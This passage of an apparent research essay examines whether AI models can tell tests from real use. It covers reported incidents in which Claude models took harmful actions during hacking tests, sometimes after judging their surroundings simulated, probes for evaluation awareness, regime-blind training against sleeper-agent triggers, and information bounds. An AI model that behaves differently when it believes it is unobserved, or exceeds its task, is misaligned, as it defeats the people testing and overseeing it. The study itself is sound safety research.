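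Hiding the difference between tests and real use is safe only if the AI behaves carefully whenever its surroundings might be real. An AI that is willing to do damage in tests becomes more dangerous as tests become more realistic. Clear limits on what the AI may touch would help, because they apply in both tests and real use, and the AI can follow them without knowing which it is in. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated such limits. When researchers reran the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

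Realistic tests can also endanger people outside them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to deliberately give models internet access during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's tests.

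Anthropic now also requires outside testers to run such tests in sealed environments without internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The rule protects third parties, but it makes real internet access a clue to a deployed model that it is not in a hacking test of this kind. This is the one-sided limit that Vojta warned about. Developers could convincingly imitate the internet inside the sealed environment, but that is among the most expensive things to stage.

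Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to test whether its newer models would behave better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped in the real world.

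The newer models' lower rates could come from better training, or from the models' awareness that someone was testing them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after further tests, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why these models had behaved better.

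## Networks trained to discard the difference

Testers can't remove every clue from a test, but developers could train the network to discard the clues before it acts. In this method, called adversarial removal, they train a probe to tell training from deployment using the network's internal activations, and they train the network to do its task in a way that makes the probe fail.

### Training a network against a probe

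One early use of adversarial removal was to hide sensitive attributes, such as a person's sex. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) describes four parts that learn together. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers. A decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list, a predictor to do the actual task, and an adversary to detect the sensitive attribute. The encoder is trained to help the decoder and the predictor succeed and to make the adversary fail.

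The encoder and the adversary are hard to balance. If the adversary is too good, no small change to the encoder fools it, so the encoder gets little guidance on how to improve, but if the adversary is too weak, fooling it achieves nothing. One possible remedy discussed in the paper is to pause the adversary's training while it is right more than 90% of the time, and the encoder's training while the adversary is right less than 60% of the time.

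Ganin and Lempitsky's domain-adversarial training, which came slightly earlier, uses the same idea to make a network work on data from a new source. If a probe can't identify which of two cameras took a photo from the network's activations, what the network learned from one camera should carry over to the other. Their method places a "gradient reversal layer" between the network and the probe. The layer passes activations through unchanged but reverses the corrections that come back from the probe. The same training step therefore trains the probe to identify the source and trains the network to make the source harder to identify.

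### Why a random label is easier to remove than a fixed fact

Christiano noted in a comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that an adversary is a useful test only if it doesn't already know the hidden fact, so adversarial removal works better for some facts than for others.

The regime meets this condition. Suppose developers show a network 10,000 prompts in random order, half of them tests and half real requests. Without the network's activations, a probe can classify only half the prompts correctly, even if it was built with full knowledge of how tests differ from real use. If it does better with the activations, they must carry information about whether a prompt is a test.

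Facts about people don't change from one prompt to the next, so an adversary that has learned them can answer questions about people correctly without reading anything from the network. To turn these facts into a random variable, developers would have to repeat the entire training in many worlds with different kinds of people. They could instead give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn about people by itself, but the network might be able to hide what it knows from such a weak adversary.

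Under one proposal, a system could, for example, optimise a social network's news feed while an adversary kept it from understanding psychology better than a simple baseline model does. A commenter objected that the adversary needs a precise definition of the forbidden knowledge, and that the system would find whatever solution the definition missed.

### What probes find in current models

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes to look for a representation of the difference between testing and deployment inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open 80-layer model. They preferred probes to asking the model whether it was being tested, because the question is itself a hint that it is.

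The researchers built their best general-purpose probe from pairs of short dialogues. In each pair, a user asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, and the reply is "yes" in one dialogue and "no" in the other. The difference between the average activations for the "yes" and "no" dialogues gives a direction inside the network. To classify a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its activations lay along this direction.

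On a set of test and deployment descriptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. A probe built only from the difference between "yes" and "no", without any question about testing, scored 0.682, so part of the 0.816 may have little to do with tests. On four sets of safety tests for deception, the original probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, and more than 80% in three of the four sets.

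In August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reported similar probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but described either a real user or an evaluator. They used it to distinguish honesty-test prompts from real ChatGPT requests. At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. For the two models whose training stages were available, the distinction already existed after pretraining and became clearer when developers first trained them as assistants.

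The probes barely predicted whether a model's answer would show signs that it thought it was under evaluation. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for such signs, and at least 93.9% of answers got a 0. Among the honesty-test prompts, the ones that the probe scored as most test-like weren't noticeably more likely to produce these signs, and the link was about as weak as for a random direction.

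The researchers also tried to steer the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as the models generated text. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in one model, but only by 0.7 and 0.2 in two others. In a fourth, the effect was irregular and the model sometimes returned nothing. Pushing towards "deployment" had no consistent effect, because the models already made almost no remarks about tests. The direction influences what some models write about tests, but the researchers didn't measure whether the models behaved more safely. Santos-Grueiro notes that Hua and colleagues found steering could make models behave as if deployed even when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test. Developers can steer a model this way without first removing its knowledge of the regime.

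Probes of this kind may not detect the regime at all. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) partly controlled for prompt format and found that standard probes mostly detected format. They failed when tests and real requests swapped formats. Nayan and colleagues report that the same study found a real signal of context once the training pairs separated context from format. Developers who want a network to discard information about the regime need to separate the two as well. If all their tests look like exams, training against the probe teaches the network to discard exam style, and the network could still recognize a test written in a different style.

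### How regime-blind training works

Santos-Grueiro applied adversarial removal to the regime in February 2026, calling it regime-blind fine-tuning. The network's parameters, θ, and the probe's, ψ, pull in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over ψ of the average of L_task − λ · L_probe

L_task is the network's error on its ordinary task, L_probe is the probe's error in naming the regime, and λ sets how much the second matters. The probe wants L_probe to be small, and the network wants it to be large. Each training step has four parts:

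1. Take a batch of prompts with known regimes and record the network's activations.
2. Adjust the probe so that it reads the regimes from these activations more accurately, leaving the network alone.
3. Calculate the network's task error and the probe's error.
4. Adjust the network to lower the first and raise the second.

The developers want a probe to be right only half the time. A probe that is always wrong is as bad for them as one that is always right, because anyone could reverse its answers to tell training from deployment.

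The probe reads the output of the network's last layer at the last word or symbol of the text. Santos-Grueiro chose this point because the network produces its next word right after it. Removing information much earlier might damage the network's general language ability.

Santos-Grueiro tested two open models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on three small tasks. None of them involves actual tests and real use. A word or two in the prompt stands in for the regime:

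| Task | One regime | Other regime | Failure in the second regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | The user is a scientist | The user is a flat-earther | The model calls the Earth flat |
| Sleeper agent (a model with a hidden trigger) | The year is 2025 | The year is 2026 | The model adds a command that deletes a database table |
| Data leakage | Ordinary request | Request with a debug marker | The model reveals a memorised key |

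In the first two tasks, the training examples teach the failure. In half of the sycophancy examples, a flat-earther asks about the shape of the Earth and is told that it is flat. The two parts of the objective then conflict, because the network can't give different users different answers if its last layer contains no information about who is asking. In the data leakage task, the examples have harmless answers in both regimes, so the two parts don't conflict. These examples never contain the key, and the paper doesn't explain how the models memorised it.

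### Failures that disappeared and came back

Training lasted only 80 steps. Santos-Grueiro started with zero pressure on the network to defeat the probe and gradually increased it, reaching 1 in the Qwen runs. The same training without this pressure fixed none of the failures.

| Task | Model | What happened to the failure | What happened to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen | Stopped only at a pressure of about 1.0 | Fell to chance at about 0.5 |
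| Sycophancy | Llama | Stopped at about 0.375, then returned | Fell to chance only at much higher pressure |
| Sleeper agent | Qwen | Never stopped | Kept reading the year |
| Sleeper agent | Llama | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned | Accounts differ |
| Data leakage | Qwen | Stopped at about 0.83 | Fell towards chance at the same point |
| Data leakage | Llama | Stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again | Never fell cleanly |

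Only the Qwen data leakage run fits the theory neatly. The probe stopped detecting the debug marker at the same pressure at which the model stopped revealing the key. This is also a task whose training examples didn't reward the failure.

On the sleeper-agent task, the probe could still detect the year in Qwen, and the model still wrote the deletion command at the highest pressure. Santos-Grueiro takes this to mean that this probe, at this point in the network, is too weak to disrupt a strongly encoded trigger. The conflict in the objective could also explain the result, since the task rewarded the model for writing that command in 2026.

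In Llama, all three failures stopped and then came back as the pressure rose. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the network first loses the simplest way of representing the regime and then finds another. If so, a developer who stopped training while the failures were absent would see a success that slightly more training would undo.

Qwen's sycophancy result shows that blindness doesn't guarantee good behaviour. From a pressure of about 0.5, the probe could no longer distinguish scientists from flat-earthers, but the model still told the flat-earther that the Earth is flat. It may have kept the information in a form that the probe couldn't read. Or it may have started telling everyone that the Earth is flat, since a model that can't tell its users apart has to give them all the same answer, and the method doesn't ensure that the answer is true. The published measurements cover only the flat-earther's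 prompt, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### How much the measurements can support

Santos-Grueiro calls the sudden changes "stability cliffs" and compares them to phase transitions. But each risk figure comes from a single fixed prompt, and the model always picks the most likely next word. It gives the same answer every time, so the measured risk can only be 0% or 100%. Any change in measured risk will therefore look sudden, even if the probability the model assigned to the bad answer fell gradually.

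Simple word searches determine whether an answer counts as a failure. In the sycophancy task, an answer fails if it contains "flat", "plane" or "ice wall". "The Earth is a planet" would fail because "planet" contains "plane", and "The Earth is not flat but round" would count as both a failure and a correct answer. In the sleeper-agent task, any answer to the 2026 prompt that contains "table" counts as an attack.

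The probe's results are just as coarse, because all 120 training examples for sycophancy are copies of two sentences, one for each kind of user. Apart from random noise during training, the network produces the same activations for every copy, so the probe can only get both sentences right, one right or neither. A result at "chance" means that it gets one right by giving the same answer for both.

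The effect of more pressure is also hard to separate from the effect of more steps, because the pressure rises throughout training. Santos-Grueiro planned a second phase to separate them, with new runs that each kept the pressure constant. The paper lists the chosen pressures but reports outcomes only from the first phase.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. The list for the second phase gives 0.06 as a typical point in the range where Qwen's sycophancy changes, but the graph of that run shows the change near 1.0. For Llama's sleeper agent, a caption describes the probe as near chance, but the text and the summary table say it stays above chance. For data leakage, the main text measures usefulness on a separate prompt without the debug marker, while the appendix counts every answer to the debug prompt that doesn't reveal the key. Under the appendix's definition, usefulness is 100%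 minus the risk, so it would have to rise as the risk fell, but the paper reports that Qwen's usefulness stayed stable.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that regime-blind training makes it harder, but not impossible, for a network to change its behavior by regime. Developers could publish how well a specified kind of probe detects the regime from a model. Santos-Grueiro would treat this result as one piece of evidence about the model, but wouldn't use it to settle whether to release the model.

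### How information limits risk

If a network really did lose nearly all its information about the regime, how far could its behaviour still differ between testing and deployment? Santos-Grueiro derives a limit. Suppose the harm from an action lies between 0 and B. The risk in a regime is the average harm there, and the risk gap is the difference between the two regimes. Then

risk gap ≤ B × √(2I)

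I is the mutual information between the regime and what the AI observes, when both regimes are equally likely at the start. It is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A route slightly shorter than Santos-Grueiro's takes four steps:

1. Let TV be the total variation distance between the AI's actions in the two regimes. Even if deployment moves as much probability as possible from harmless actions to the worst ones, it moves only TV, so the risk gap is at most B × TV.
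2. Mix the two sets of actions evenly. Each regime's actions are at a distance of TV/2 from the mixture. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture is at least 2 × (TV/2)², or TV²/2.
3. The mutual information between the regime and the action is the average of the two divergences, so it is also at least TV²/2. It follows that TV is at most √(2I).
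4. By the data-processing inequality, I is at least as large for the AI's observations as for its actions, so the limit holds for the observations too.

| Information about the regime | Largest possible risk gap under the bound |
|---|---|
| 0.00125 nats (one flip of the slightly biased coin) | 0.05B |
| 0.02 nats (about 16 flips) | 0.2B |
| 0.28 nats | 0.74B |
| 0.5 nats or more | B |

The bound is almost exact for one coin flip. An AI that does the worst possible thing whenever the coin lands heads does so 50% of the time in testing and 55% in deployment, a gap of 0.05B. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound is vacuous because the gap can never exceed B. The 0.28 nats in the table is roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 could get from one transcript, given its AUROC of 0.89 and the same bell-curve assumption as before. Current models can therefore get close to the vacuous range from one transcript.

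To guarantee a gap of at most 1% of B, designers would have to reduce I to 0.00005 nats. Even the best possible probe would then be right at most 50.5% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that accuracy from 50% takes about 40,000 independent examples, but Santos-Grueiro's sycophancy task has only two independent examples.

### Actions that do harm only in the real world

The first step of the derivation assumes that an action does the same amount of harm in both regimes. Suppose an AI publishes a program whenever somebody asks it to. In a sealed test the program reaches nobody and does no harm, but in deployment it does the greatest possible harm, B. The AI behaves identically in both regimes and may have no information about which it is in, so the bound gives a risk gap of zero when the actual gap is B.

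Santos-Grueiro's definitions allow harm to depend on the regime, and the appendix maintains that the bound covers this case. But the proof uses the harm an action does in testing for both regimes. (It also arrives at twice the stated bound and then drops the factor of 2 as a matter of convention. For harm between 0 and B, the smaller figure is correct.) A version that covers both cases needs another term:

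risk gap ≤ B × √(2I) + D

D is the largest difference, for any single action, between the harm it does in testing and the harm it does in deployment. In the example, D equals B, so removing information from the AI achieves nothing.

The case is plausible, since the code that Claude Mythos 5 published during a hacking test would have been harmless in the simulation it described in its reasoning. Testers can set D to zero by scoring each action by the harm it would do if the surroundings were real. They then have to estimate that harm, because they can't observe it in a sealed test.

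The bound also concerns everything the AI observes, while regime-blind training checks only one point in the network. A language model writes one word at a time, and each new word depends on the earlier layers' activations for the whole text so far. Information about the regime can affect later words through those activations without passing through the point that the probe reads. There is little opportunity for this in a short answer to a fixed prompt, but much more when an agent writes thousands of words. Nguyen and colleagues also found that their probes detected the regime most clearly in layers 23 and 24 of 80, far from the last layer.

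### When a probe fails but the information remains

A probe can fail because the information is gone or because the probe can't detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how easily developers can confuse the two. They trained networks to hide demographic facts about each text's writer from an adversary, a classifier trained alongside the network to predict those facts. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished networks' representations of the same texts predicted the facts substantially better than chance. The result held for several tasks and demographic attributes.

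The network had learned to defeat one adversary. Santos-Grueiro's probe figures also come from an adversary trained alongside the network it was probing. A new probe would be a better test, and it would probably succeed on the sycophancy task, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations.

A probe can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose two activations are each +1 half the time and −1 the other half. They always have the same sign in testing and opposite signs in deployment, so their product identifies the regime perfectly. But each activation averages zero in both regimes, so a probe that looks for a difference between averages, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, finds nothing. Santos-Grueiro's probe could learn to compare two signs, but it would probably fail if the regime depended on whether an even number of thirty activations were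 positive.

Santos-Grueiro expects training to favour simpler codes, because complicated ones take up capacity and are less stable. A complicated code would also be of little use in the last layer. After that layer, the network only rescales the output and computes a weighted sum for each candidate word, which can't do much with a hidden pattern of signs. Earlier layers could still store the regime in this form for later layers to decode.

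Pushing the network harder to discard an attribute doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) found that stronger censoring didn't help, and described a way to transform censored representations that made the hidden attribute easier to infer again. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

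Newer methods aim to remove an attribute so that no kind of probe can recover it. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps only some dimensions of the data, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover. At some settings, the accuracy of probes fell nearly to chance. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing methods were still vulnerable to probes that detect complicated patterns, and that its own method resists them.

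According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), it was unclear whether earlier methods removed an attribute or only made it harder to find. The paper's method has a mathematical guarantee, but only under stated conditions on the whole population of data, and a finite sample can't fully confirm those conditions. The method can also replace the removed value with a chosen one, which developers could in principle use to give a deployed model the internal signal for "test". But the main demonstration removed gender from representations of text used to predict people's professions, a far simpler setting than an AI agent that keeps receiving new evidence about whether it is in training or deployment.

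Even complete removal would cover only the differences that developers had labelled, and before a model's release the only real conversations they can label are with older models. Santos-Grueiro hopes that regime-blind training will also protect against unknown triggers, because any trigger that works by signalling deployment should lose its effect. His experiments don't test this, because the prompts used to measure failures contain the same cues as the training examples. Researchers could test it by training a network to ignore the year and then checking whether it also ignores another sign of deployment, such as a notice that monitoring is off.

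## What a system loses when it cannot identify its environment

A network that discards evidence about whether it is in training or deployment may also discard information it needs for its task. Robotics gives some idea of how much worse it might perform as a result. A robot has to cope with friction, masses and motor strengths that it can't observe directly. In a simulator, researchers can reveal these properties to one policy, hide them from another, and compare how well the two perform.

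### Making reality one more variation

Robots often learn in simulation because practice on real machines is slow and breaks them. But every simulator is somewhat wrong, and a policy can come to depend on its mistakes. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, explored a remedy called domain randomisation, in which designers vary the simulator so widely that the real world may look like "just another variation". The paper's network, trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, located real objects with an accuracy of 1.5 cm.

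Designers can vary the physics too. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy to push a puck to a target with a simulated arm. They varied 95 properties, including the puck's friction and the height of the table, and chose new random values for most of them in each episode. The policy then controlled a real arm without further training.

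*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) states the goal formally. Let ξ be the properties of one simulated environment, ν the distribution they come from, and V_ξ(π) the average reward of policy π in that environment. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of V_ξ(π) over ξ drawn from ν

The policy never receives ξ. It can learn actions that work tolerably well for every ξ, or it can infer ξ from what happens and act accordingly.

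A system needs much more training when its simulator varies. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). The policy needed about three years of simulated experience when the simulator was fixed, and about 100 years to do equally well in simulation when the simulator was fully varied. On the real hand, however, the policy trained with variation managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, while the one from the fixed simulator managed zero.

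*GzDRL* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which a simulated drone balances a pendulum. A policy trained with properties that varied by up to 10% earned slightly less reward during training than one trained without variation, 398 against 428. In tests with varied properties, it earned a higher average reward, 643 against 440, although results differed widely between episodes.

### Policies that work out where they are

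Peng and colleagues argued that a policy needs memory to infer the physics of its environment. For instance, a single observation of a slow-moving puck doesn't show whether the puck is heavy or the push was weak. Their policies with memory handled more variation than those without it, and transferred better to the real robot arm.

The OpenAI team made the same comparison with its robot hand, running ten trials per policy. The policy with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, and its best trial reached the limit of 50. Two versions without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5, never got past 15, and often got stuck and ran out of time.

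These figures probably don't measure the effect of memory precisely, because the team tested the policies at different times and the hardware kept breaking. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of the same policy with memory on updated equipment, in which its median fell from 13 to 2, so hardware changes can matter as much as memory.

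The simulated comparison avoids this problem, though it had only one training run per design. Memory helped there too when the simulator varied, but with a fixed simulator, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. So the memoryless policy could do the task, but it couldn't adapt to an environment it hadn't identified.

The policy's memory contained information about the environment. Nobody had trained the policy to record a block's size, but after it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, a classifier that read its memory correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

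Akkaya and colleagues tested whether a policy that manipulated a Rubik's cube was using information about its environment. In simulation, the policy's first attempt to turn a new face of the cube to the top took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which settled at about four seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, it slowed down again and then recovered. When they changed the physics and left its memory intact, it also failed more often, perhaps because it was still acting as if nothing had changed.

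The policies had been trained with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the variation as a policy improves. More variation made the environment easier to read from a policy's memory. Using the memory of the block-turning policies, a classifier judged the block's size correctly 68% of the time with the least variation and 83% with the most. Variation makes it harder for a policy to tell reality from simulation, but training with it also rewards the policy for working out which environment it is in.

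### Half a second of memory

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, measured what such knowledge is worth to a four-legged robot. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and its training has two stages:

1. A policy learns to walk in simulation while receiving a summary of its environment. A network compresses 17 numbers, including friction, payload and motor strength, into eight.
2. A second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the robot's last half-second of movement. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on dry ground.

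The real robot uses the estimate, since nobody can supply the true values. The researchers compared several versions in simulations whose properties changed about once a second:

| Version | What it knows about its environment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true summary | 76.2% |
| RMA | An estimate of the summary | 73.5% |
| Robust | Nothing, in training or in use | 62.4% |
| System identification | An estimate of the physical properties themselves | 56.5% |
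| RMA without adaptation | No current estimate, though it trained with the summary | 52.1% |

The robust policy, which never had information about its environment, succeeded 13.8 percentage points less often than the expert, and RMA recovered about four-fifths of that loss. Kumar and colleagues explain that the robust policy became "very conservative" because it had to suit every environment at once.

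Taking information away from a policy that had learned to use it did even more harm, lowering its score by 24.1 points. Designers who plan to withhold information in deployment should therefore consider withholding it in training too.

The system-identification result suggests that a policy doesn't need full information about its environment. Estimating the physical properties was harder than estimating a summary of how they should affect the robot's movements, and it led to worse walking. An information limit could in principle let such a summary through and block other details.

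### Letting designers identify the environment

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) again compares ordinary domain randomisation with training a policy that receives an estimate of the physical properties. It concludes from earlier research that using the simulator's true values of these properties to guide training helps policies transfer to reality.

Designers can also identify the environment themselves. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares measuring the system a policy will run on with varying the simulator more widely. A few measurement runs closed most of the performance gap. Once any measurements were available, training at the measured values worked significantly better than varying the simulator around them. The result applies to systems whose properties can be recovered from such measurements.

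This approach reduces the difference between training and deployment and leaves the policy with less to infer. But designers have to measure the system again whenever it changes, which is too slow for a robot that has just stepped onto oil.

### The price of caution

In a hypothetical example of how the value of information relates to its risk, an agent is in one of two equally likely environments, A or B. The agent gets a reward of 10 for the action that matches its environment, 0 for the wrong one, and 6 for a cautious action in either environment.

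An agent that knows its environment earns 10. An agent that knows nothing about its environment does better by being cautious, which earns 6, than by guessing, which earns 5 on average. If the agent has a sensor that is right with probability q, following it earns 10q on average, so the sensor is worth following when q exceeds 60%.

Suppose A occurs only in testing and B only in deployment. A policy with harmful aims could do damage whenever the sensor indicated B. It would then do damage in a fraction 1 − q of tests and a fraction q of deployment cases, a difference of 2q − 1.

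| Sensor accuracy | Best average payoff | Possible difference in the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 points |
| 55% | 6 | 10 points |
| 60% | 6 | 20 points |
| 80% | 8 | 60 points |
| 90% | 9 | 80 points |
| 100% | 10 | 100 points |

Above 60% accuracy, every improvement that makes the agent more useful also lets it behave more differently in deployment. Below 60%, the sensor creates a risk without any benefit, so designers could remove it without making the agent less useful. But an agent can combine weak clues, and about 26 flips of the slightly biased coin in the first section would together reach 60% accuracy.

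The threshold assumes that the sensor is equally reliable every time. Suppose instead that it reveals the environment with certainty one time in five and otherwise reveals nothing. An agent forced to guess would be right 60% of the time, but one that is cautious whenever the sensor reveals nothing earns an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

### Knowing the ground without knowing the regime

In the example, a system that identifies its environment also learns whether it is in training or deployment. The robots are different because they benefit from detecting how slippery the floor is, not whether it is real. A slippery floor is evidence of deployment only if slippery floors are more common there than in training. Even then, a policy trained only on simulated floors may not have learned what real ones are like.

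Repetition could still reveal whether a policy is in training or deployment. In training, the simulator draws a new cube size for each episode, whereas a real hand may handle the same cube every day. Suppose a policy had memory across episodes and could always classify the cube as larger or smaller than average. In training, the chance that the cubes in 11 consecutive episodes would be all larger or all smaller than average is 1 in 1,024. If the real cube never changed, such a run would give the policy ten bits of evidence that it was deployed.

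A policy that starts every episode with an empty memory can't detect this. RMA's estimator uses only half a second of movement, yet the robot succeeded almost as often as the expert, so a severe limit on memory does little harm to walking. But an assistant can't learn what its user wants in half a second, and Shah expected the most useful AI systems to be those that learn the most about what people want.

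### A limit on hiding the domain

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on how accurate a network can be if its internal features don't reveal where its inputs come from. They consider two domains, S and T, which could be training and deployment. The network turns each input into features, Z, and a single predictor uses only these features to answer yes or no. Y is the correct answer, and ε_S and ε_T are the predictor's error rates in S and T.

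The limit uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, d, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square is the mutual information, in bits, between an observation and its domain when both domains are equally likely. If the right answers differ between the domains at least as much as the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

The proof has three steps:

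1. The distance between the right answers in S and T can't exceed the length of a detour through the network's predictions. The detour runs from the right answers in S to the predictions in S, on to the predictions in T, and from there to the right answers in T.
2. By the data-processing inequality, the middle part is at most d(Z_S, Z_T). The other two parts are at most √ε_S and √ε_T, because predictions that are rarely wrong must be distributed much like the right answers.
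3. It follows that √ε_S + √ε_T is at least d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T). Squaring both sides gives the result, since (√ε_S + √ε_T)² is never more than 2(ε_S + ε_T).

Suppose that half the requests in a safety test are harmful, compared with 1% of real requests, and that a model should refuse only the harmful ones. If the model's features are identically distributed in both regimes, the theorem implies that its two error rates add up to at least 14%. A direct count raises that minimum to 49%. The model refuses the same share of requests in both regimes, but the correct shares differ by 49 percentage points, so its error rates must add up to at least that much. For example, if it refuses 1% of requests, it is wrong about at least 49% of the test requests.

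A harmful request is evidence of a test. In this example, such a request is 50 times as likely in testing as in deployment, which is about 5.6 bits of evidence. A network therefore can't remove all information about whether it is in testing or deployment without losing some information about which requests are harmful.

Developers can avoid this particular conflict by training the probe on the same proportion of harmful requests from each regime, so that harmfulness no longer helps it tell the regimes apart. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend matching the distribution of right answers as well as that of the features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match only the features "fundamentally flawed" when the right answers are distributed differently.

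Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with a gradient reversal layer to read handwritten and photographed digits. The proportion of each digit differed between collections. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly at first, then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the original collection kept rising. This fits the theory, although the theorem covers only yes-or-no answers and the task had ten possible answers.

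### What the limit leaves out

The theorem assumes that each input has one right answer and that the predictor receives only the features. It counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do, and has no equivalent of the cautious action.

Hiding the domain can do harm even when the bound is zero. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" for the upper half. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" for the lower half. A simple rule that answers "yes" only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right for every input in both domains.

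A network could hide the domain by adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input. All the inputs would then lie between 0 and 1, with identical distributions. But 0.8 would mean "yes" in training and "no" in deployment, so any answer would be wrong in one of them, and the two error rates would always add up to 100%. The theorem gives a bound of zero because half the answers in each domain are "yes". *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring robot skills from simulation to reality, calls this kind of failure "cross label matching".

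### When hiding the regime costs nothing

Information about the environment is valuable only if it can change the best action. If one action in the payoff example scored 10 in both environments, an agent that cannot identify its environment would choose it and do as well as an agent that can.

Zhao and colleagues prove a corresponding upper bound. The error rate in a new domain is at most the sum of the error rate in the old one, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and a measure of how much the right answers differ for the same input. The same bound holds for features instead of inputs. If the features have the same distribution and the same right answers in both domains, accuracy in training carries over to deployment. Both conditions must hold after the network has discarded information about the domain, which is why the shifted inputs above fail.

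Much of what people want from an AI is the same in a test as in real use. A sum has the same answer in both, and a model should refuse to help build a biological weapon in either. The right behavior in Santos-Grueiro's data leakage task also didn't depend on the setting, and Qwen reportedly remained useful in it.

Tests of hacking skills are an exception. The model should break into the practice target but leave real systems alone, and it may not be able to do both if it can't tell them apart.

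Even when the best action is the same in training and deployment, the clues that distinguish them may be useful for other purposes. A model can infer from the current date that it is deployed, but a model trained to ignore the date can't tell a user whether their passport has expired.
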